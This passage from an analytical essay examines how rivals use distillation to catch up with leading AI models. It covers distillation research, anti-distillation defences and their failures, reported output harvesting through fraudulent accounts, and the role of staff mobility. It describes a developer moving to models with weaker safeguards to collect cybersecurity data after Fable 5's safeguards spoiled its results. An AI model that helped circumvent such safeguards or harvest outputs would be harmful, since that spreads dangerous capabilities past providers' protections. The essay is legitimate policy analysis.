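Several developers now use on-policy distillation on their own models. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with a version that uses several teacher models, and GLM-5 among those that use related ideas.

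In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the Xiaomi method. They make three copies of one model and use reinforcement learning to train one in mathematics, one in following instructions, and one in software engineering. The original model then attempts problems from all three fields, and the specialist for each field scores its attempts. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the original model closed 91% to 95% of its gap to the specialist in every field. Fine-tuning on the specialists' saved answers did as well for following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering.

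On-policy distillation also needed fewer samples. In software engineering and instruction following, the student reached the specialists' level after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per field, while reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the fields needed 150,000 to 180,000. Someone still had to train the specialists, so a follower saves the most when another developer has paid to train its teacher. But a rival can't get a teacher of this kind, because the specialists were closely related to the student and the method used their probabilities.

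In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what a student model can learn from a teacher model's text alone. The teacher compared several of its own answers with the student's attempts, wrote a marking scheme, and marked each attempt against that scheme without being told which model wrote the attempt. The student was a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 15.6% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, and the teacher averaged 56.5%.

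| Training method | Access to teacher | Student's average afterwards | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on saved answers | Text | 17.3% | 4% |
| On-policy, scored by probability | Probabilities | 32.8% | 42% |
| On-policy, marking scheme | Text | 45.9% | 74% |

The marking scheme gave better results than the teacher's probabilities, although it used less information about the teacher. Hong and colleagues tested both on a fixed set of attempts. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the marking scheme ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the probabilities did so only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The teacher can assign a higher probability to a fluent mistake than to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style. Withholding probabilities may therefore protect a developer less than one would expect.

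The method also worked with a commercial teacher, GPT-5.2-chat. Training with only the text it returned raised the same student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%. But the teacher has to write and apply marking schemes throughout training, so a rival would have to pay for a constant stream of requests, which the seller could notice. Lambert argues that developers can't afford to use the strongest models this way during reinforcement learning and that the resulting grades are messy. Hong and colleagues used a very small student, so their result doesn't settle whether Lambert is right about frontier models.

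Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoided the stream of requests by collecting 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat in advance. They trained a second model to tell these answers from the student's and rewarded the student for fooling it. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 on a chat test graded by another AI, against the teacher's 51.7, but it had already scored 50.0 before distillation. When Hong and colleagues tried the same method on competition mathematics, it added between 2 and 7 points, while the marking scheme added 21 to 41. As in 2023, a test of conversational quality made imitation look more successful than it was.

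### What limits the transfer

A student's base model limits what it can learn from any teacher. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 scored between 28.9% and 72.6% on AIME 2024 after training on the same 800,000 samples. The best, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, beat the largest, a Llama model with 70 billion. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) points out that on-policy methods also need a student that already performs adequately, because grading hopeless attempts teaches it little. A follower far behind the leader therefore can't skip the expensive work of building a good base model.

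Hiding reasoning traces creates another obstacle, because Lambert thinks answers would be very hard to train on without them. In the marking-scheme experiment, though, the student learned a lot from GPT-5.2-chat's visible answers. However, a written solution in mathematics already shows much of the reasoning, while a working program or a single recommendation shows less of how the model reached it.

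The strongest available model is also not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller model that does worse on several of the same tests, by 23 points on one of them. Student models trained on mathematics with QwQ-32B as the teacher nevertheless averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, against 64.8% for those trained with R1. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and more capable outside model as the teacher, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% before training to 51.6% after it, and to below 1% with another version of the scoring formula. At the start of training, the outside teacher's probabilities differed from the student's by nearly five times as much as the specialist's did.

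Nobody has fully explained why a student model learns well from some teacher models and not others. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, describes cases where adding a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse, and calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem". A follower may need many trial runs before a new teacher's outputs improve its model.

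When a leader announces a better model, its rivals can usually train on outputs from other models instead. If an older open-weight model would work almost as well for this, the new one speeds them up very little, however far ahead it is. Lambert makes a similar argument about today's open-weight models, and expects distillation to contribute a shrinking share of final performance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Lambert makes an exception for a new field where the leader is far ahead and the follower has nothing of its own to start from. A few good examples from the leader can then get the follower's reinforcement learning started, though the follower still has to do a lot of filtering and further training.

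Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used in training Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two leading Chinese open-weight models, but could help train their successors. If so, when a follower crosses a threshold within a few weeks of the leader's first public release, distilling that model probably contributed little.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

If a model trained by imitation can only approach its teacher's level, distillation can shorten a follower's lag but not put it ahead. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitators were roughly limited to the level of the model they copied. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MAD-OPD*, also describe a ceiling for students trained by on-policy distillation from a single teacher, because the students inherit the teacher's mistakes.

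Students sometimes outperform their teachers. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, the student scored higher than the specialist that taught it on five of seven tests. Most of the margins were under one point, so it may be fairer to say the student equalled the specialist. A second round on the smaller model provides stronger evidence. Starting from the distilled student, they used reinforcement learning to train new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, which on average scored slightly higher than the original specialists.

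Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to good internal distillation. But Anthropic controlled both models and could choose the data freely. For a rival, the more realistic way to overtake a stronger model is to distil from it first and then do its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the distilled models it published, although it thought this could improve them substantially.

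### Defences and their cost to users

A developer that wants to sell answers without helping competitors train their models can hide the reasoning traces or show only a summary, but honest users then lose information too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that summaries can introduce errors and obscure key steps, which gives users less reason to trust the answer.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposed leaving the model's reasoning trace visible but making it less useful for training other models. As the model writes, the system favours plausible tokens that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them. It estimates this effect with a stand-in student, since the seller doesn't know what model a rival will train. A single setting controls how far the system departs from the model's normal writing.

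The protection also makes the teacher model worse. On school-level mathematics problems, it cut a student's accuracy by about 40% but lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 20%, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds stray tokens, incoherent structure and grammatical errors in the traces. A company would have to sell every customer a noticeably worse product to hinder the few who train models on its outputs, and it is hard to imagine one doing so while its competitors sell undamaged answers.

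More recent proposals try to prevent distillation while better preserving the usefulness of the model's outputs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a second model to rewrite the traces so that they keep their meaning but are less useful for training a student model, and finds that this hurts stronger students' performance more. That is encouraging, because the rivals most likely to cross a dangerous threshold have strong students. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains the protection into the model and penalizes straying too far from its normal output.

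Defences have performed worse in broader tests. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluated defences that alter a model's output and found them generally insufficient to prevent distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title. A defence that only delays a rival could still be worth having, but these results give little support for assuming that the outputs of a model on general sale can't be used to train other developers' models.

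A seller can also watermark its answers with a hidden pattern and later check whether a suspect model reproduces it. The trace-rewriting paper reports that this check needed few queries and raised almost no false alarms. The result can support a complaint, and the prospect of being caught may deter a company that worries about its reputation, but the rival already has the capability by the time the seller detects the copying.

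### From mathematics to hazardous skills

The experiments described here tested mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and chat. None measured skill at cyberattacks or making weapons, so any conclusion about those skills rests on analogy.

Attacking software most resembles programming. A program can often check whether an exploit works, and DeepSeek found such reliable checks essential for reinforcement learning. A capable follower could therefore improve without a teacher, and would need the leader's outputs mainly to get started. Long attacks may also be hard to learn from saved text. Fine-tuning transferred least in software engineering, where Ma and colleagues let the model take up to 50 turns on a task. The 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview completed for AISI is more like those tasks than like a mathematics problem.

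Work in biology or chemistry is harder to check because the result may depend on a laboratory experiment. A follower therefore has less to gain from reinforcement learning and more from a good teacher, particularly as Guha and colleagues found that training data doesn't need careful checking. But knowledge seems to transfer less readily than problem-solving. When Hong and colleagues trained their student on science and medical questions with GPT-5.2-chat as teacher, it gained only 0.8 points on a graduate-level science test and 1.6 on a health test, where it had started at 83. Their result may not be typical, since the OpenThoughts student beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by 20 points on the same science test, with different data and a different base model.

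If a student model learns only what its training data covers, safeguards on the teacher model should help keep dangerous skills from spreading. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs improved only on tasks that the data represented well, and that they also picked up ChatGPT's tendency to decline questionable requests. A rival that asks a well-guarded model about attacks would mostly collect refusals. But if Mythos Preview's attack skills emerged from general improvements, as Carlini and colleagues wrote, a rival could gain some of those skills by training on the model's ordinary programming help, which no seller can refuse to provide.

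In 2015, Hinton and colleagues trained a student model to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher model's outputs, but removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted one number to make the student readier to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned when shown other digits. Customers of a commercial model don't get those probabilities, and recognising digits is very different from writing exploits. A developer could test whether harmless answers pass on attack skills, without releasing anything, by training one copy of a model on a stronger model's harmless programming answers, leaving another copy unchanged, and giving both the same attack exercises.

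## Records of output harvesting by rival developers

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions internal research in which a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks, even when the answers used to train it contained little about those subjects. The company gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

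If the reported figures are roughly right, Chinese developers collected well over a hundred million of Claude's answers in the summer of 2026. This is good evidence that followers use distillation and can start quickly, but we can't tell much from it about how much sooner distillation gets them to a given capability, because nobody has observed the same companies working without it.

### Who collected what

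Anthropic made its first detailed accusation of output harvesting on 23 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's reply), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

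MiniMax made most of the requests. It sought Claude's abilities in using software tools and in agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to mark answers against set criteria, which resembles the marking-scheme method that worked well for Hong and colleagues. For politically sensitive questions, it also collected replies that would satisfy Chinese censors.

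Anthropic also accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of harvesting Claude's outputs, in a letter to two American senators dated 10 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged operators affiliated with Alibaba had made over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

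| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

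Some of this traffic never became training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. The Chinese developer SenseTime bought exchanges that other people had saved, which would not appear in a count of its own requests. Several of the companies also obtained reasoning traces that Anthropic had meant to hide, so hiding them is a weaker defence than it appears.

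All these numbers come from Anthropic, which made the accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger countermeasures, labels the February and June counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts similar accusations that Google and OpenAI made in February. But Anthropic also has a motive to think the harvesting matters a great deal, because it supports restrictions on chip sales to China and used the February disclosure to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show those restrictions to be failing.

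### One day from release to collection

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is the best evidence of how quickly harvesting can follow a release.

A follower can therefore start learning from a leader's new model almost immediately. MiniMax already had its questions and a system for collecting answers, so it only had to change which model it queried. It didn't need to decide whether the new model's abilities were worth pursuing. In the race models, that decision accounts for most of the delay.

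It is harder to judge how much the new model sped up MiniMax's work. If Anthropic had not released it, MiniMax would presumably have kept collecting answers from the old one, so its gain was the difference between the two as teachers on about half its requests. MiniMax sent the other half elsewhere, perhaps because older models were good enough for many tasks, or because it wanted to test the new model before relying on it. Testing first would have been sensible, since a stronger model is often a worse teacher.

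MiniMax still had to filter the answers, train on them, check that they helped, and do its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, and followed the campaign through to the launch. Anthropic did not publish how long that took, or how much better the finished model was than it would have been with answers from the older Claude. Either number would be more useful here than the count of exchanges.

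### The American advisory and its dates

The White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it significantly shortened development and cut its cost.

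The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' progress. They did not compare distillation with the other inputs. A company could collect a billion answers and still make most of its progress through its own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 came out. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

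Later versions of V3 and R1 explain much of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Data from Claude 3.7 could have gone into the spring updates, and data from Sonnet 4.5 into V3.2. But Sonnet 4.5 data can't have reached DeepSeek by the middle of 2025, so either the period or the list is wrong. The agencies probably used "R1 and V3" loosely for everything DeepSeek trained that year.

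On that reading, the list doesn't help explain the original R1, whose release did the most to persuade people that China had nearly caught up. None of the listed models available before R1 was a reasoning model. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of taking hidden reasoning traces. That points to OpenAI's o1, which isn't on the list.

The claim most relevant to Mythos Preview is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Three days later the American government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, so it could have used Fable 5 for about 17 days before then.

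*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, counting only from July. It also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the accusation. The short timeline is a good argument against the idea that Fable 5 produced K3, but a weaker one against the agencies' claim, because Moonshot could have trained most of K3 earlier and added Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning. At its average rate for May to July, about 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected some four million in 17 days, though it would have had little time to filter them, train on them and test the result in the same period.

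Anthropic's own account gives the claim little support. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, states that only one of the company's distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The attempt on Fable it describes in detail was Zhipu's, and it says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to the older Opus models. The agencies may have had other information. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". Lambert thinks Fable came too late. Some late use of Fable data seems possible, but it can't account for K3's large base model, which must have been mostly finished before 9 June.

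### What the answers could add to a training run

Lambert offered a rough conversion from exchanges to training data in Interconnects, guessing that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February,

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model, on 20 billion tokens and would consider ten times that amount reasonable. The two companies' exchanges would contain 8 to 20 times as many tokens as Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset.

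The guess may be high. In agentic coding, a model rereads the program and its own earlier steps at every turn, so successive exchanges repeat a lot of text. The agencies also described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, means closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange.

| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February (16.4 million) | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
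| Alibaba, May to July (151 million) | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

For agentic coding, finished tasks may be a better unit to count than exchanges. If a task takes 50 turns, the limit Ma and colleagues set in their experiment, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges cover 260,000 tasks. If filtering then removes nine in ten, 26,000 are left. That is still a useful set for teaching one skill, though gains continued up to about a million examples in the OpenThoughts experiments.

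In February, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and suspected that they came from a small team whose work most of the company didn't know about. That was a fair judgement at the time, but in July DeepSeek was making that many requests roughly every four hours.

These amounts are small compared with everything a model is trained on. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, and the February exchanges equal between 0.1% and 3% of that. The percentage understates their value, because a token of Claude's reasoning is much more useful for training than a token of ordinary web text. But a follower also needs reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the computation there goes into generating attempts, which the follower's own model has to do. The harvested outputs could supply most of the data for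 a fine-tuning stage and give reinforcement learning a better start, but the follower would still have to pay for nearly all the rest of the training.

Token counts don't measure how much a developer gains by using the leader's model as a research assistant. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and to work on model architecture, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and tests. A developer might gain more from a few thousand good answers about its own training code than from millions of saved conversations.

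### Does it explain how China keeps up?

China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies use too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry credited China's AI development to technological self-reliance, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry's description of distillation is true in general, and Anthropic agrees with it. The dispute is about whether a company had permission to collect another model's answers, which doesn't affect how much it can gain from them.

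*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It describes distillation spreading from academic work into ordinary industrial use with official encouragement, though the government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. According to an American official, Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

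The papers Reuters describes are modest. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A February 2026 paper used GPT-4o, then nearly two years old, to write plans for coordinating AI agents. The first case looks like a follower reacting to a leader's advance. In the second, the researchers found an old model good enough, and leaders' recent announcements would have made little difference.

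An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The timing is some evidence against the American view, though it isn't decisive. In the benchmark index that SCSP reproduces, China's deficit fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. Most of the narrowing came before or around late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the distillation campaigns, and the gap widened while they were under way. However, Chinese developers may have used American outputs earlier without anyone recording it, and the gap in 2025 might have grown more without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that the narrowing alone doesn't show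 what caused it.

I find it more useful to ask what these companies would do if they lost access.

Without answers from American models, Chinese developers could have their own models attempt problems many times and keep the correct attempts, use open-weight teachers, or pay human experts to write examples, as American developers do. All of these take more time or computing power. Lambert notes that Chinese developers often have money but too few chips to spend it on, so buying answers from an American model is a way of getting more computing power. Losing access to those answers would set them back about as much as losing the chips needed to produce similar data themselves.

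These companies go to some trouble to get Claude's answers, which shows that the answers are worth something to them, but not necessarily much, since they are cheap. Mowshowitz argues similarly that Moonshot would clearly distil even if it helped only a little. Lambert doesn't think the February campaigns were crucial to the companies' abilities, and doubts that anyone could easily express their effect as a change in the lag. That view seems closer to the evidence than the agencies' term "core". But Lambert makes an exception for fields where a follower has nothing of its own to start from, and this could apply to cyberattacks.

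### What restricted release changes

Nobody can distil a model they can't query. The existence-proof effect can begin with an announcement, but distillation has to wait until outsiders get access, or until somebody passes them the outputs. If *A* is the date of access, *d* is the time a follower then needs to cross with the help of the leader's answers, and *F*₀ is the date on which it would have crossed anyway, then

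*F* = the earlier of *F*₀ and *A* + *d*

Suppose the leader crosses the capability threshold in January, the follower would have crossed it alone in October, and distillation takes three months from first access. If the leader sells the model from January, the follower crosses in April, six months early. If sales start in May, the follower crosses in August, two months early. Each month the leader withholds the model delays the follower by a month, until July, when distilling this model no longer helps.

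Access to Mythos Preview and related models was substantially restricted, partly by accident. The public could use a model from this family for about three of the 85 days between the announcement on 7 April and the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and all the distillation campaigns it had found targeted models on general sale. It might have missed some, though a large campaign would have been hard to hide among so few users.

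Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic first dated the start of Alibaba's campaign, which drew on Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to 15 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It told the senators that distillation could help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner. This is plausible if attack skills grow out of general coding ability, as Carlini and colleagues suggested. But Opus 4.6 had almost never managed to turn the Firefox flaws into working exploits, so a developer training a model on its answers would have had to work out that last and hardest step itself. The date is also weak evidence that the announcement prompted Alibaba to start, since rivals were already distilling Claude in February.

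A developer can use safeguards to restrict access to one skill while still selling access to the rest of the model. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to collect other models' answers about cybersecurity, which is the clearest recorded case of a rival pursuing a dangerous skill. It tried Fable 5 first and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to another American developer's leading model, using Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on those two models to be weaker. Zhipu still got its data from another developer's model, so the skill was only as well protected as the weakest safeguards on any model capable enough to teach it.

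The technology newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) argues that withholding models would cause only "a temporary setback for some labs". Its author had visited most of the leading Chinese developers and concluded that they distil because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay professionals to write and check training examples, but such an industry is fairly easy to build and would appear if developers needed it. On this view, independent companies would suffer most, while developers inside large technology groups could use data from their parent companies' other businesses.

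Later evidence weakens the last point. Alibaba, one of the groups said to have less need of American models' answers, ran the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, and Xiaomi ran one too. They may have been able to manage without those answers, but they evidently preferred to have them. The argument about substitutes holds up better, and Lambert adds a commercial reason to doubt that restrictions will last. A developer could offer its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert expects no leading company to stop selling direct access for long.

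Delaying followers by even a few months could be worthwhile, because it would give software owners time to patch many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found before another developer's model could find them.

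## Staff moves, leaks and theft: court records and labour studies

A developer can keep customers away from a model, but the people who built it still know how they did it, and they can resign. Studies of older technologies show that documents are often a poor substitute for such people. In AI, staff moves probably spread know-how steadily, whether or not anyone has announced a new capability. But they are too slow to explain how a rival catches up within two or three months of an announcement by hiring someone after it.

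### What written accounts leave out

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968, but the work stayed classified for two years. Most British physicists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first journal article followed in June. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

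Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Money wasn't the obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

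Some of the gaps in the published accounts were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to show you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

Other gaps arose because the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, but someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance would stop the laser working.

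People also learn from experience which details they can ignore. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

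The laboratories learned through twelve main links, only four of which involved someone moving for a long period. The rest were visits and telephone calls. Skills that aren't written down in any paper can therefore spread without anyone changing jobs, and a count of job changes would miss most of these links.

Know-how can also take much longer than six months to spread. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the result in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

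The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. If such experts misjudged the practical work, a rival that has only read about a method could easily misjudge it too.

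Nobody can copy a laser workbench exactly, but a rival that obtained an AI developer's training code would get every setting in it, including those whose importance nobody had noticed. Full code is therefore closer to a working laser than to a circuit diagram. The rival still wouldn't learn from the code which experiments had failed or which odd results to worry about, and might have to adapt it to different chips. Former staff could help with all of that.

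### Michigan's accidental experiment

It is hard to measure how much know-how moves with people. If a company improves after hiring from a rival, the recruits may have caused the improvement, or they may have joined because they saw it coming. To tell these apart, researchers have looked for changes in the law that made it harder to change employers, for reasons unrelated to the firms.

*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) uses a change in Michigan law as a natural experiment. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Michigan had banned these agreements since 1905, but repealed the ban in 1985 as part of a general reform of antitrust law, apparently by accident. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes as a reason for the reform, and two Michigan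 employment lawyers said the change surprised them.

The researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who, before the change, had worked in Michigan or in ten other states that didn't enforce non-competes. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so a different employer on the next patent indicates a move. After the change, turnover among Michigan inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states.

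The effect was stronger for specialists. For an inventor one standard deviation more specialised than average, the rate of moving fell by a further 12.4%. The two effects multiply:

(1 − 0.198) × (1 − 0.124) = 0.70

Under non-competes, specialist inventors became about 30% less likely to move in a given period, compared with similar inventors elsewhere. A programmer with general skills can take a job in another industry without breaking a non-compete, but a specialist's best offers tend to come from direct competitors. The same is presumably true of someone who knows how to train frontier models.

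The estimate depends on the other states being a good guide to what would otherwise have happened in Michigan. The raw rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers did not fall after 1985. It levelled off in the 1980s while the rate elsewhere kept rising, and then jumped in the late 1990s. Patent records also miss people who don't patent, and moves made between one patent and the next. The later published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, reached the same overall conclusion.

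A study of who changes jobs can't show what knowledge they take with them. Marx and colleagues cite earlier work on this question, including Almeida and Kogut (1999), who used patent citations to study how knowledge spreads within regions and linked that spread to engineers changing jobs. The idea is that if a firm's patents start citing a recruit's former employer, the recruit probably brought some of that employer's knowledge along. But citations record written knowledge, and Collins had objected in 1974 that counting references can't trace tacit knowledge. These studies may therefore miss the knowledge that matters most to a hiring firm.

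*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) studied the same Michigan reform and provides indirect evidence that the know-how had been valuable. After the reform, technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry than similar workers elsewhere, and those who switched earned less, probably because their old skills were less useful in their new jobs. Fewer workers also moved into new types of technical work. Non-competes may therefore keep know-how from rivals even when staff leave, for example when an AI researcher takes a job at a bank instead of at another AI developer.

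### California's ban

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where a nineteenth-century statute, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, makes non-competes void. Marx and colleagues note that the courts have upheld it, and that a 1971 ruling stopped employers from avoiding it by writing another state's law into their contracts. They also discuss Ronald Gilson's 1999 argument that the ban was the original cause of Silicon Valley's fast-moving job market. A later study found that computer workers there changed employers more often, but it couldn't rule out local culture as the reason.

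A developer in California can still require staff to sign confidentiality agreements and can sue over stolen trade secrets. Both remedies depend on finding out what a former employee said at a new job, which is difficult.

Even an enforceable non-compete would give limited protection to a method that many people know. Suppose *n* people know it and each has a yearly chance *m* of moving to a rival. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one moves within *t* years is

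1 − exp(−*n* × *m* × *t*)

The table uses assumed values of 10% for *m* and six months for *t*. The second column applies Michigan's 19.8% reduction, and the third shows the result if rivals double their recruiting success.

| People who know the method | No non-competes | Non-competes enforced | Poaching doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 63% | 55% | 86% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

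The 10% figure is illustrative, and people often leave in groups, which makes long periods without a departure more likely than the formula implies. Still, if a hundred people know a method, rivals will probably learn something about it within months under any of these assumptions. An announcement that sets off a round of poaching matters most when only a few people know the method, but a single recruit may know only part of it.

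### xAI's claim that OpenAI went after its secrets

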